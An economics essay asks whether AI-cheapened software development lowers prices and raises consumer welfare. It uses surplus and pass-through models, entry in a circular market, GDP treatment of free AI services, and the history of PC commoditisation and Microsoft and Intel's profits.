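# Do users gain when AI makes software cheap? Consumer welfare and the evidence from earlier commoditisation

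## What commoditisation means and how its gains are counted

Commoditisation is the process by which rival products become close substitutes, so that suppliers compete mainly on price. Wheat is the textbook case, since a miller can swap a Canadian shipment for a Ukrainian one and lose nothing. Manufactured goods can also become commodities. BDC, Canada's business development bank, gives the example of the personal computer, which once competed on its features and now sells mainly on price. Open-source software (code that anyone may use and change without paying) and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) have since brought further rounds of commoditisation to the computer industry. Artificial intelligence may be starting another in the writing of software. AI models that produce code have cut the cost of making a program, and the price of using those models has fallen steeply.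 But suppliers may keep the saving instead of lowering their prices.

Economists and marketing scholars use "commoditisation" to mean more than falling prices. *Toward an understanding of industry commoditization* (Reimann, Schilke and Thomas, 2010) lists four features: products grow more alike, customers grow more sensitive to price, changing supplier gets easier, and the industry becomes more stable. The paper treats commoditisation as a matter of degree and measures it in a survey of 141 companies from ten industries. The third feature is the difficult one for software. Even if two accounting packages do exactly the same things, a firm with ten years of records in one will not move to the other to save a few dollars a month.

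Some writers doubt that commoditisation describes many products. *The Myth of Commoditization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, takes the toaster, which people often cite as the fate of every technology, and argues that after more than a century of competition, toaster makers still succeed or fail through design, choice of customer and new features. That seems right as a warning against treating any product as a pure commodity. It is a weaker objection to using the word for movement towards that state, which is its most useful sense for software.

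### Cheaper models, cheaper code, cheaper software

People who discuss AI and software prices often run together three different things that can get cheaper.

- **The input.** Providers of AI models bill business customers by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. A fall in the price per token makes an input to software cheaper.
- **Production.** This is the whole cost of writing and maintaining a program, most of which has traditionally been the pay of programmers.
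- **The product.** This is what the buyer of the finished software pays.

A hypothetical payroll software company spends $10 million a year on developers and $200,000 on AI models. If the price of the models halves, the company saves $100,000, or about 1% of the total. If the models improve enough to do half of the developers' work, the company could save millions, even if the price per token doubles. The company wouldn't have to charge its customers less in either case.

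The Federal Reserve (2026) draws a related distinction between two costs for firms that adopt AI. The first is the cost of running a model each time it is used. Outsiders can observe this fairly well, and the price of the specialised chips involved has dropped steeply. The second is the one-off cost of fitting a model into a firm's own systems so that it takes over a whole workflow and not just an isolated task. This cost is often large, and nobody observes it directly. The best-documented price falls are therefore in running costs, and they may be a poor guide to the cost of integration.

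### Costs, markups and surplus

A **fixed cost** is one a supplier pays once, however many users there are. Writing a program that fills in tax returns, for example, takes the same work for a thousand customers as for a million. **Marginal cost** is the cost of serving one more user or one more request. For ordinary software it is tiny. The World Economic Forum's *Economists have got GDP calculations wrong for years* (2019) says an additional copy of a digital good costs "basically zero". AI software is a partial exception, because each question to a chatbot uses computer time, so a heavy user costs the supplier more than a light one.

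The **markup** is the amount by which price exceeds marginal cost. If a photo editor sells for $60 and each sale costs the supplier $1 in card fees and support, the markup is $59. The supplier still has to recover the cost of writing the editor, so the markup is not profit.

**Consumer surplus** is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. A photographer who would have paid up to $200 for a $60 photo editor has a surplus of $140. **Producer surplus** is what suppliers receive minus the cost of supplying those units, excluding fixed costs. If supplying the photographer's copy costs $1, the producer surplus on that sale is $59.

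The photo editor on sale this year is seldom the same as the one on sale five years ago, so comparing prices over time requires a **quality-adjusted price**, which is a price corrected for improvement in the product. If the editor still costs $60 but now removes a background in seconds, a task that once took the user an hour, its quality-adjusted price has fallen. AI makes comparing prices over time harder. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that many AI systems improve substantially with no matching change in price, and that standard methods may miss the gain.

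The usual remedy is a hedonic index. Statisticians compare the prices of many versions of a product to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. When a new version replaces an old one, they add the estimated value of its extra features to the old version's price and compare the new version's price with that total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives the example of a $250 27-inch tube television that is no longer sold and is replaced by a $1,250 42-inch plasma. The sticker price rises by 400%. But the Bureau estimates that a set with the new features would have cost $1,345.02 in the earlier period, so the quality-adjusted price falls by 7.1%.

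The method needs a reasonably steady list of features, and software changes at least as fast as smartphones do. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports that statisticians long ruled the method out for smartphones because the features that mattered kept changing, and that the Bureau began to use it for them only in January 2018.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has 100 potential users, each of whom wants one copy. The user who values it most would pay almost $100, the next a dollar less, and so on down to someone who would pay almost nothing. If P is the price and Q is the number of copies sold, demand is P = 100 − Q. Suppose also that an extra copy costs nothing to supply.

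A supplier with no rivals picks the price that brings in the most money. Its revenue is P × Q, or (100 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 50 and the price is $50. It takes in 50 × 50 = $2,500. The most its customers would have paid ranges from $50 to $100, so each gains between nothing and $50. Their total gain is the area of a triangle, ½ × 50 × 50 = $1,250.

Now suppose close substitutes appear and competition drives the price to $5. Ninety-five people buy, and their surplus is ½ × 95 × 95 = $4,512.50. Suppliers take in 95 × 5 = $475.

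| | Price of $50 | Price of $5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in use | 50 | 95 | +45 |
| Users' surplus | $1,250 | $4,512.50 | +$3,262.50 |
| Suppliers' surplus | $2,500 | $475 | −$2,025 |
| Total | $3,750 | $4,987.50 | +$1,237.50 |

The users' extra $3,262.50 has two sources. The 50 people who were already buying save $45 each, which makes $2,250, and every dollar of it comes out of the supplier's pocket. The other $1,012.50 goes to the 45 people who now buy and previously went without. (Suppliers also collect $225 from these newcomers, which is why they lose $2,025 overall and not the full $2,250.)

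The $2,250 is a transfer from the supplier's owners to users, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on who those people are. Some may be both, since households own shares in software companies through their pensions. The $1,012.50 is a gain that nobody had before. It goes to the forty-five people who now have the program but previously went without, even though making copies for them would have cost nothing.

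The two parts also require different evidence. A price list and a count of existing customers are enough to estimate a transfer. Showing a gain beyond the transfer requires evidence that more people use the software, or use it more. A 90% price cut that attracted no new use would still be worth $2,250 to the existing customers here but would add nothing to the total.

The example leaves out the fixed cost of writing the program, which can change the answer. If the program cost $1,000 to write, $475 in sales would not cover that, and a company that expected a price of $5 would not write it. If AI cut that cost to $400, one supplier could cover its costs at the $5 price, but two suppliers that each wrote their own version and split the sales could not.

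### When the user is a firm

Many of the users who buy software are firms. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international handbook on national accounts, describes cloud computing as primarily an input into the production of other goods and services. When a supermarket chain pays $1 million less for its stock-tracking system, the "users' surplus" in the table above is extra profit for the chain. Its shoppers gain only if the chain lowers its prices or improves what it offers, for example by having fewer empty shelves. The share of the saving that reaches shoppers in these ways, which economists call pass-through, depends largely on how much competition the chain faces.

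National accountants make the same distinction. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the example of a salesperson who uses a chatbot to translate a question into the customer's native language. The chatbot is then an intermediate input, like the shop's electricity, and counting it would not directly raise gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. A household's use of the same chatbot for itself is final consumption, and counting it would raise GDP.

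It is hard to measure how much of the use is by households and how much is for work. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that households account for less than half of free digital content in the United States. They based the split on surveys from 2007 to 2016 that asked people how much of their internet time was for work, extended it using later surveys and expert judgement, and applied the same method to AI. They warn that their GDP adjustment is very sensitive to such choices, so their estimate of the household share is rough at best.

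A figure for what AI tools are worth to "consumers" can also include some value that people get in their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users of AI tools in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), and 48.6% of them used the tools for work.

### Why free products hardly appear in GDP

GDP is nearly useless for measuring the gains from free software, because statisticians value what a commercial firm produces at the price it charges. If the price is zero, the recorded value is also zero, however many people use the product.

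The cost of supplying a free product does enter the accounts indirectly. According to the United Nations draft, a company with a free basic version recovers the cost in the price of its premium version. A website funded by advertising recovers it from advertisers, who recover it in turn from their customers. The accounts therefore include the supplier's total output, but they have no entry for the household that uses the free product.

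For AI the missing part is large, because most users don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz compare 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan with an estimated 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so fewer than one user in twenty-five was paying for it. The share was higher in the American survey of March 2026, where about a quarter of users had a paid subscription to some AI tool.

GDP can also fall when users gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in the *GDP-B* paper that when WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, GDP reflected the lost sales of texts but not what people gained from WhatsApp. The same would happen if the price of the program in the worked example fell from $50 to zero. Users' surplus would rise from $1,250 to $5,000, while recorded sales would drop from $2,500 to nothing.

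Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that advertising revenue doesn't measure what free services are worth to users, because advertisers pay for the number of people who look, regardless of how much the service benefits them. A site of great value to a few thousand people earns less than a trivial one with millions of visitors. Some important free products, including Wikipedia and much open-source software, carry no advertising at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that GDP measures production and was never meant to capture welfare, and they take this as the reason for a second measure alongside it.

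Nakamura and colleagues use a method closer to ordinary accounting. They treat free content as barter, in which users give their attention or data in exchange for a service, and they value the service at what it cost to provide. By this measure, American businesses supplied $1,489 billion of free content in 2025, including television, print and company websites as well as AI. Counting households' share would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points a year between 1995 and 2022. They think AI is the likely reason for the increase.

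That conclusion depends on an assumption about prices. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI-made content fell by 41% a year relative to prices in general, but half of the index behind that figure comes from the growth of the datasets used to train AI models. Doubling the size of a dataset does not make answers twice as good, so AI's contribution could be much smaller or larger than estimated. They also state that a valuation at cost is not an estimate of welfare. To estimate welfare, economists have to measure what users would lose without the product, for instance by asking them how much money they would accept to give it up.

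## How cheaper development turns into lower prices

AI mainly cuts the cost of writing a program, since copying one already cost almost nothing. Writing is a fixed cost, and a lower fixed cost gives an established supplier no direct reason to charge less. In the earlier example of a program with 100 potential users, a supplier with no rivals does best at $50, where it takes in $2,500. If the program cost $1,000 to write, the supplier's profit is $1,500. If AI cuts that cost to $400, the profit rises to $2,100, but $50 is still the best price because the supplier saves the same $600 whatever it charges.

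Users gain if lower development costs let competitors enter the market. A company that could not have recovered a development cost of $1,000 from its share of the market may be able to recover $400. A change in marginal cost, unlike a change in development cost, alters the most profitable price even for a supplier with no rivals. This matters for programs with AI features, which cost more to run.

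### How much of a change in marginal cost reaches the price

If each copy in the example costs c to supply, a monopolist's profit before fixed costs is (P − c) × (100 − P), which is largest when P = 50 + c/2. If c rises by $10, the price rises by $5, so pass-through is one half.

Now suppose n firms, each with marginal cost c, sell identical programs, and each decides how many copies to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given (Cournot competition). Each firm sells (100 − c)/(n + 1) copies, and the price is (100 + nc)/(n + 1). Pass-through is therefore n/(n + 1), which is two thirds with two firms and ten elevenths with ten. Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost, so the whole change in cost reaches the buyer.

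The same formula shows how many firms can enter. When copies cost nothing to supply, the price is 100/(n + 1) and each firm's revenue is the square of that number. If writing the program costs $1,000, two firms can cover that cost, each charging $33.33 and taking in $1,111. A third firm would reduce each firm's revenue to $625, below the $1,000 cost. If writing the program costs $400, four firms can just break even, and the price is $20.

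These fractions apply when every firm's cost changes by the same amount. If only one firm's cost falls, pass-through in the Cournot model is the industry-wide figure divided by the number of firms, according to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. If one of ten firms saves $1 a copy, the market price falls by about 9 cents. The first software company to cut the cost of running its AI features therefore keeps most of the saving until its rivals catch up.

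The fractions also depend on assuming a straight-line demand curve. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) develops a more general framework, from which RBB Economics take the pass-through formula 1/(1 + θ(1 + E)). θ runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and E measures how the demand curve bends. A straight line has E = 0, which gives the fractions above. But if a 1% price rise always reduces sales by 2%, a monopolist charges exactly twice its marginal cost, and a $1 cut in that cost lowers its price by $2.

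The common view that competition raises pass-through relies on marginal cost staying constant as output grows, as *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2024) shows. If marginal cost rises modestly with output, firms with more market power can pass on a larger share of a cost change. This could matter for AI services when computing capacity is short and each extra user costs more to serve than the last.

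Marginal cost is only a small part of the price of most conventional software, though, so its pass-through hardly affects what users pay. If card fees and support fall from $1 to 50 cents a copy, the monopolist in the example lowers its price from $50.50 to $50.25.

### When the buyer adds a markup of its own

An AI provider often sells to a software company, which sells to its own customers. If both companies have market power, those customers pay two markups.

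Suppose the software company needs AI services for each copy it sells, and these cost the AI provider $20 to supply. Demand is still P = 100 − Q, and neither company has competitors. The AI provider maximises its profit by charging the software company $60, and the software company then charges its customers $80. If the provider's cost falls to $10, it charges $55 and the final price drops to $77.50. Customers receive $2.50 of the $10 saving because each company passes on half of the change in its own costs. RBB Economics give the general rule that the pass-through rates at each stage are multiplied together.

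A single company doing both jobs would have charged $60 before the fall in cost and $55 after. Customers would get the same prices if competition removed the markup at either stage. Rival providers of equivalent AI models could push the wholesale price down to cost, or rival software companies could resell the AI services without a markup. So competition among AI providers can help users of a program even if the program has no close rivals.

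The two companies could also use a contract to avoid double markups, which arise when the provider adds a markup to every token it bills for. The provider would instead charge its own cost for each unit of use and take its profit as a fixed fee. Another option is to merge. Kuhn and Vives (1999), in *Excess entry, vertical integration, and welfare*, set out conditions under which a merger between a monopoly supplier and the firms it sells to leaves nobody worse off.

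If the software company's customer is a supermarket chain, there is a third stage, in which the chain may or may not pass its saving on to shoppers. If the chain pays for software by the transaction, a lower software price reduces the chain's marginal cost, and it may pass on part of the saving. If it pays a flat annual licence fee, the fee is a fixed cost, so the chain has no more direct reason to lower its shelf prices than the software supplier had when coding became cheaper.

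### How entry lowers the markup

The Cournot example treats rival programs as identical, but real programs differ, and a restaurant and a dental practice may want different accounting packages. The usual model for this case, from Salop's *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (1979), represents customers' tastes as points on a circle.

Suppose L customers are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, and N firms are equally spaced around it. Each customer buys one program, which is worth less to them by t times its distance from their ideal. Each firm has marginal cost c and fixed cost F. The price and the number of firms follow in four steps.

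1. **The customer on the border.** A firm charges p₁ while its neighbours charge p. A customer at distance x from the firm is 1/N − x from the neighbour, and finds the two equally good when p₁ + tx = p + t(1/N − x). This gives x = 1/(2N) + (p − p₁)/(2t).
2. **Sales.** The firm serves customers out to x on both sides, so it sells 2xL = L × (1/N + (p − p₁)/t) copies. Raising its price by $1 loses it L/t customers.
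3. **The markup.** At the best price, the extra dollar from each of the firm's L/N customers just balances the markup lost on the L/t who leave. So L/N = (p − c) × L/t, and the markup p − c equals t/N.
4. **Entry.** Each firm earns a markup of t/N on L/N customers, or tL/N² in total. New firms enter as long as that exceeds F. Entry stops when N = √(tL/F), at which point the markup is √(tF/L).

The markup is proportional to the square root of the fixed cost, F. If F falls by 90%, the markup falls by 68%, to √0.1 of its old level. The number of firms more than triples, so customers also find programs closer to what they want.

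Coding may be only a small part of F, which also includes design, testing, security reviews and finding the first customers. If coding is 20% of F, a 90% fall in the cost of coding lowers F by only 18%, and the markup by about 9%. Even if coding became free, the markup would fall by less than 11%.

The table shows both cases for a market with 100,000 customers, a taste cost of $400 for the full distance round the circle, and a fixed cost of $400,000 a year for each firm. The average distance from a customer to the nearest program is a quarter of the gap between adjacent firms, so the average taste cost is t/(4N).

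| | Before | Coding cost falls 90%, coding is 20% of F | All of F falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per firm | $400,000 | $328,000 | $40,000 |
| Number of firms | 10 | 11.0 | 31.6 |
| Markup | $40.00 | $36.22 | $12.65 |
| Average taste cost | $10.00 | $9.06 | $3.16 |
| Markup plus taste cost | $50.00 | $45.28 | $15.81 |

The average customer gains $34.19 a year if the whole fixed cost falls by 90%, and $4.72 if only the coding part falls by that much. Firms break even before and after the change, so users receive the entire gain. If no new firms could enter, the ten original firms would each save $360,000 a year when the whole fixed cost fell by 90%, and their customers would gain nothing. The results include fractions of a firm because the number of firms, N, is treated as continuous.

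The formula has held up fairly well, but its best-known generalisation doesn't carry over well to software. In *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, Barro (2024) lets customers buy more when the price is lower and obtains nearly the same markup, along with a square-root rule for entry. This approximation works when the markup is small compared with marginal cost, but in software the markup is usually large by comparison. For software, the formula therefore depends on each customer buying one copy whatever the price, which seems reasonable for a business that needs one payroll system but less so for a photo app that many people would go without.

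The derivation also requires customers to value the program highly enough. In the table's starting position, a customer halfway between two firms pays a $40 markup and bears a $20 taste cost, so everyone must value their ideal program at least $60 above marginal cost. If they value it somewhat less, each firm charges the most that the halfway customer will pay. Another entrant then brings programs closer to that customer's taste, and firms can charge more. Salop finds that in this situation higher costs lower prices in the long run, so cheaper development would raise prices. This is most likely in a new market with few sellers and buyers who are only mildly interested.

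Finally, the model describes where a market settles, but not how long that takes. It assumes that customers can change supplier freely, so switching costs would slow the process or stop it before it is complete.

### When AI also raises the cost of each use

A payroll program that AI helped to write can run as ordinary code, with a marginal cost as low as before, but a built-in AI assistant adds a charge for each use.

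In the circle model, the price is c + √(tF/L), which is marginal cost plus a markup. A rise in marginal cost that affects all firms equally passes through in full. This follows from the version of the model in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry* (Gu and Wenzel, 2026) if unit costs do not vary with scale. The price therefore rises whenever the AI charge per customer exceeds the fall in the markup. In the table, the break-even charge is $27.35 a year if the whole fixed cost falls by 90%, but only $3.78 if just the coding share, 20% of the fixed cost, falls by 90%. An assistant that costs $10 a year per customer would lower the price by $17.35 in the first case and raise it by $6.22 in the second.

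A monopolist protected from entry would not cut its price when coding became cheaper. With straight-line demand, it would raise the price by half of any AI charge, so the $10 assistant would add $5. Prices could therefore rise even when a technology has cut the supplier's total costs.

When a subscription adds an AI assistant and raises its price, users may still be better off. If the assistant is worth more to them than the increase, the quality-adjusted price has fallen. But a supplier that bundles the assistant into every subscription also charges customers who never use it.

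### Can there be too much entry?

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, argue that free entry can bring in more firms than is good for society. A firm deciding whether to enter counts all the sales it would make, including those it would take from rivals. But a customer who switches to a nearly identical program gains little, and the economy has paid to write both programs. In their example of Cournot competition with identical products, seven firms enter when three would be best, and the loss is 7.8% of the largest surplus the market could produce.

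The circle model has the same tendency. A planner who could limit entry, but not control prices, would choose half as many firms as the free market. At the table's starting position, that means five firms instead of ten. The saving in suppliers' fixed costs would exceed the loss from poorer fit by $1 million a year. But the markup would rise from $40 to $80, so users would be much worse off unless they shared in the suppliers' profits. Excess entry is therefore a weak objection to the claim that users gain from cheaper development.

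Cheaper development also makes duplication less wasteful. In the example, the loss from excess entry drops from $1 million to about $316,000 a year when F falls by 90%, even though the number of surplus firms rises from five to about sixteen. Mankiw and Whinston prove more generally that the loss from free entry disappears as the set-up cost approaches zero, provided that the price approaches marginal cost as firms multiply.

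That condition fails if the firms behave as a cartel. New firms then split the same monopoly profit into smaller shares and spend it on set-up costs, while customers keep paying the monopoly price. When set-up costs are small, the waste in the cartel example is half of the potential surplus. Software would resemble this if new suppliers matched the established firms' prices and competed only through advertising and sales staff.

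Too few firms may enter, rather than too many, when a new program would suit some customers much better than the existing ones, because its supplier may not be able to collect the full value of that improvement. Gu, Rasch and Wenzel note in *Price sensitive demand and market entry* that later work on circle models has also found cases with too little variety. For software, too little variety seems at least as likely as excess entry. A tenth general-purpose to-do list mostly takes users from the other nine. But the first decent scheduling program for veterinary clinics may do a lot of good, in a market that was previously too small to cover the cost of developing it.

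Gu and Wenzel find a stronger case against the entry of new firms when a firm's unit costs fall as it grows. Each new firm then shrinks its rivals and raises their unit costs. If economies of scale are strong enough, prices can rise as more firms enter. This effect can only be small in conventional software, because unit costs are already close to zero. It could apply to AI services if large buyers of computing get better terms than small ones.

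### When price competition lowers quality

A lower price can harm users if it removes the supplier's incentive to improve the product. Suppose an improvement to a program would cost $3,000 and attract 100 customers. A supplier with a $50 markup on each sale would make the improvement, because those customers would bring in $5,000 above the cost of serving them. At a $10 markup they would bring in only $1,000, so the supplier wouldn't make it.

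Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model this problem in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. One AI provider serves two competing companies, which fine-tune its model (train it further) on their own data. The paper's example is legal assistants from Harvey and Thomson Reuters, both built on OpenAI's models. The provider first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for using the model. The two companies then choose how much data to fine-tune on, which determines quality, and finally set their own prices.

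When the two companies compete harder on price, they charge less and have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. The provider responds by making fine-tuning cheaper, which offsets some of the resulting loss in quality. Consumer surplus rises if the costs of computing and preparing data are high, but if they are low, quality drops enough to reduce consumer surplus despite the lower prices.

In the model, a fall in the cost of computing raises consumer surplus. Consumers are harmed when price competition gets fiercer and costs are already low. Fiercer competition on quality always helps them.

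The result holds only if there is a single AI provider and the number of companies stays at two. Fixing the number of companies rules out entry, the main way cheaper development reaches users. These assumptions are reasonable for a specialised market in which two companies depend on the same model and hold data that nobody else has. They fit ordinary software poorly, especially where suppliers can choose among several AI models, including open-weight ones. The worry about thin markups applies more widely, but AI also makes improvements cheaper. If the improvement above cost $600 instead of $3,000, even the supplier with a $10 markup would make it.

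### When there is too much to choose from

More products also take longer to search through. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study a market for creative content in which AI works are cheap but of limited quality. As the volume of AI content grows, it becomes harder for every buyer to find anything good, including those who only want work by people. Zhang and Zhang call this "information pollution".

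In the baseline simulation, the share of consumers who buy something still rises from 14.4% to 48.2%, and consumer surplus more than quadruples. Further growth in AI content reduces welfare only if buyers are sensitive enough to the clutter. In the paper's illustration, total welfare declines sharply only when this sensitivity is 2.5 or more. Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.0 in their main simulation of the transition, and state that they chose the value to produce a curve in which welfare first rises and then falls. They did not estimate it from data on real buyers, so the model shows that such harm is possible but not how likely it is.

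The assumption that clutter harms every user fits social media feeds better than software. A firm that is happy with its accounting package loses nothing when a thousand new ones appear. Clutter is more likely to harm someone looking for a new phone app, because a search may return dozens of near-copies, and some faults, such as poor security, are hard to spot before use. In the circle example, a customer gains $34.19 a year from having 32 programs to choose from instead of 10. Spending one extra hour a year comparing them would cancel that gain if the hour is worth about $34. Reviews, trial periods and good search tools make choosing easier, so the benefit of cheaper development depends partly on how well they work.

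## Personal computers and packaged software: cheap machines and the parts that stayed scarce

Personal computers (PCs) became a commodity during the 1980s and 1990s. Buyers got far more computing for their money, while most companies that assembled the machines earned thin profits. Two of their suppliers, Microsoft and Intel, were much more profitable. Microsoft sold the operating system (the program that runs the computer and that other programs depend on), and Intel made the processor.

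### How rivals copied the IBM PC

IBM launched its PC in August 1981. According to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the design team had a year to produce the machine, so it bought standard parts from outside suppliers, along with a new Intel processor and an operating system that Microsoft adapted for it. IBM wrote its own BIOS, the start-up code, stored on a chip, that connects the operating system to the hardware. It also published the technical details that other companies needed to make add-on cards and programs. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for the PC by mid-1983.

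A rival could buy the same parts as IBM. It could also buy the same operating system, because Microsoft had taken care not to give IBM an exclusive licence, as Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) explains. The remaining obstacle was the BIOS. IBM held the copyright, but copyright protects a program's text, not its function. Compaq, a Texas start-up, had one group of engineers study IBM's code and describe what each routine did. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. Compaq shipped its first PC in 1983, and the following year Phoenix Technologies began licensing a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers.

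In the circle model, the markup is √(tF/L), and all three terms changed in ways that lowered it. The fixed cost of entry, F, fell once a manufacturer could license a BIOS instead of writing one. The taste cost, t, fell because clones ran the same programs as the IBM machine they copied. The number of customers, L, grew quickly.

### How far PC prices fell

The average desktop PC on sale in the United States cost $1,897 in 1976 and $1,255 in 1999, a fall of only a third. Over the same period, average memory grew from about 10 kilobytes to 70 megabytes, and processor speed from 1.35 to 414 megahertz. In *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers*, Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000) used 9,042 observations of PC models to estimate how much features like these added to the price. Their simplest quality-adjusted price index for desktops fell by a factor of about 1,660 over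 the 23 years, or 27% a year. Quality-adjusted prices for portables fell more slowly, by 21% a year between 1983 and 1999.

The value of desktop features changed by more than chance would explain in eleven of the twelve pairs of adjacent years from 1987 to 1999. The simplest index misses these changes because it assumes that a 1% increase in memory, say, adds the same percentage to the price every year. Berndt and colleagues therefore also estimated the values separately for each year from 1987. Comparing two years with these estimates requires choosing whether to price the average machine of the earlier year or the later one.

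| Average annual fall in desktop prices | Constant feature values | Changing values, earlier year's machine | Changing values, later year's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–83 | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| 1983–89 | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| 1989–94 | 34% | 35% | 27% |
| 1994–99 | 41% | 40% | 24% |
| 1976–99 | 27% | 30% | 24% |

The small difference between the annual rates in the last two columns compounds over the whole period. Pricing the earlier year's machine implies that desktop prices fell by a factor of about 4,200 between 1976 and 1999, while pricing the later year's machine implies a factor of about 600. Prices clearly collapsed, but these estimates are too far apart for a precise figure to mean much.

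The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) also questions whether the simple 8-bit machines sold before the IBM PC belong in the same series as later computers. Feenstra and Knittel, in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, raise an objection to the method that applies to every year. New software needs more computing power, so someone who buys twice the memory partly to run next year's heavier programs does not get twice the service today. An index that counts memory may therefore overstate the fall in price.

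It is also hard to tell how much of the fall came from competition among PC makers. Berndt and colleagues cite an estimate that quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by 22% a year between 1951 and 1984, when IBM dominated that market and mainframes were not a commodity. Better and cheaper electronics were lowering the price of computing before the clones arrived. None of the three indexes shows PC prices falling appreciably faster in 1983–89, when clones spread, than in 1976–83. Two of them show prices clearly falling faster in the 1990s, but chip prices began falling faster then too. Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* dates a sharp increase in the rate of decline to 1994 and 1995, when the semiconductor industry moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle.

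Comparing sellers gives better evidence of competition, since they all had access to the same cheaper chips. A study by Nelson, Tanguay and Patterson, which Berndt and colleagues review, found that between 1984 and 1991 quality-adjusted prices fell by 17.5% a year at the major manufacturers and by 24.6% at mail-order firms. Over seven years, those rates reduce a $1,000 price to about $260 and $140 respectively. In 1992 the big brands cut their list prices to match what others were actually charging. The simplest desktop index fell by 56% that year, although this exaggerates the saving for anyone who was already buying at a discount.

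### Why the profit moved to Microsoft and Intel

A computer and an operating system are complements, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Spolsky drew a rule from this: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM had done this by publishing its specifications, which brought in many makers of memory cards, disk drives and printers and made the PC more attractive. Microsoft did the same to the PC itself by licensing its operating system to every clone maker. This helped make PCs cheap, and each extra PC needed an operating system.

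Extending the earlier example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a computer costs $20 to make, an extra copy of the operating system costs nothing, and users want the two together. Demand is still P = 100 − Q, but P is now the sum of the computer's price, h, and the operating system's price, s. If each product has a single supplier that takes the other's price as given, the operating system's supplier maximises its profit by charging s = (100 − h)/2, and the computer maker by charging h = (120 − s)/2. The first column of the table gives the solution to these two equations, and the second gives the result when competition has pushed the price of computers down to cost.

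| | One supplier of each | Computers a commodity | Both commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the computer | $46.67 | $20 | $20 |
| Price of the operating system | $26.67 | $40 | $0 |
| Price of the pair | $73.33 | $60 | $20 |
| Pairs sold | 26.7 | 40 | 80 |
| Computer makers' surplus | $711 | $0 | $0 |
| Operating system supplier's surplus | $711 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Users' surplus | $356 | $800 | $3,200 |

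When computers become a commodity, users gain $444, and the operating system's supplier gains $889. It can charge more because the computer now takes less of the buyer's money. If the cost of making a computer then fell from $20 to $10, the operating system's price would rise from $40 to $45, so users would receive only half of the saving. They would do far better if both layers became commodities, but then nobody could recover the cost of writing an operating system from sales. (Linux, a free operating system, found other ways to pay for its development.)

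Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, had made a more general version of the argument to explain why inventors so often earn little while imitators, customers and other companies benefit. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as specialised factories, distribution or after-sales service. EMI invented the CAT scanner, a medical imaging machine, but could not provide the training and support that hospitals needed. General Electric could, and it overtook EMI.

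Christensen's explanation depends on how good a product is compared with what its customers need. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* (Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, 2001) drew on a six-year study of profitability. Early in a product's life, companies compete on performance, and a company that designs all the parts to work together has an advantage. Once the product is good enough for most customers, standard parts will do, and assemblers compete on price. They then need better parts to stand out from one another, so the makers of those parts have a chance to earn high profits. Christensen later named this the law of conservation of attractive profits. The law describes where opportunities for profit appear and doesn't imply that total profit stays the same. In the example above, suppliers' combined surplus rises from $1,422 to $1,600 when one layer becomes a commodity and falls to zero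 when both do.

The companies' annual reports from around 1999 fit the theory well.

| Company and financial year | Sales | Net profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to June 2000 | $23.0 billion | $9.4 billion | 41% |
| Intel, 1999 | $29.4 billion | $7.3 billion | 25% |
| Dell, to January 2000 | $25.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 7% |
| Compaq, 1999 | $38.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 1.5% |

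Measuring profit as a share of sales is slightly unfair to PC makers, because their sales include the money they pass on to Microsoft and Intel. A company that buys $800 of parts, sells the finished PC for $1,000 and makes $50 has earned 5% of its sales but 25% of the value it added. Comparing profits in dollars avoids this problem, and Microsoft and Intel were still well ahead. Together they made $16.7 billion, while the two PC makers made $2.2 billion on larger combined sales. All four companies also sold things other than PCs or parts for them, so the figures are only a rough guide to the profit on a PC.

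The theory was much less useful for predicting who would win. In the mid-1980s Teece thought that IBM's greatest complementary asset was its name, and he judged that its return on the PC "must surely have been attractive" despite the clones. He quoted an industry participant who believed that the profit and power lay with the shops, because computer makers were fighting over shelf space. He also described Intel as no longer technologically ahead of its competitors. Christensen and colleagues, writing with another 15 years of evidence, treated IBM's decision to buy in the processor and operating system as the start of a disaster. Both judgements could be right, since IBM could have made money on its early PCs and still given up much larger profits later. But none of these theories offers a reliable way to identify in advance which layer will stay scarce.

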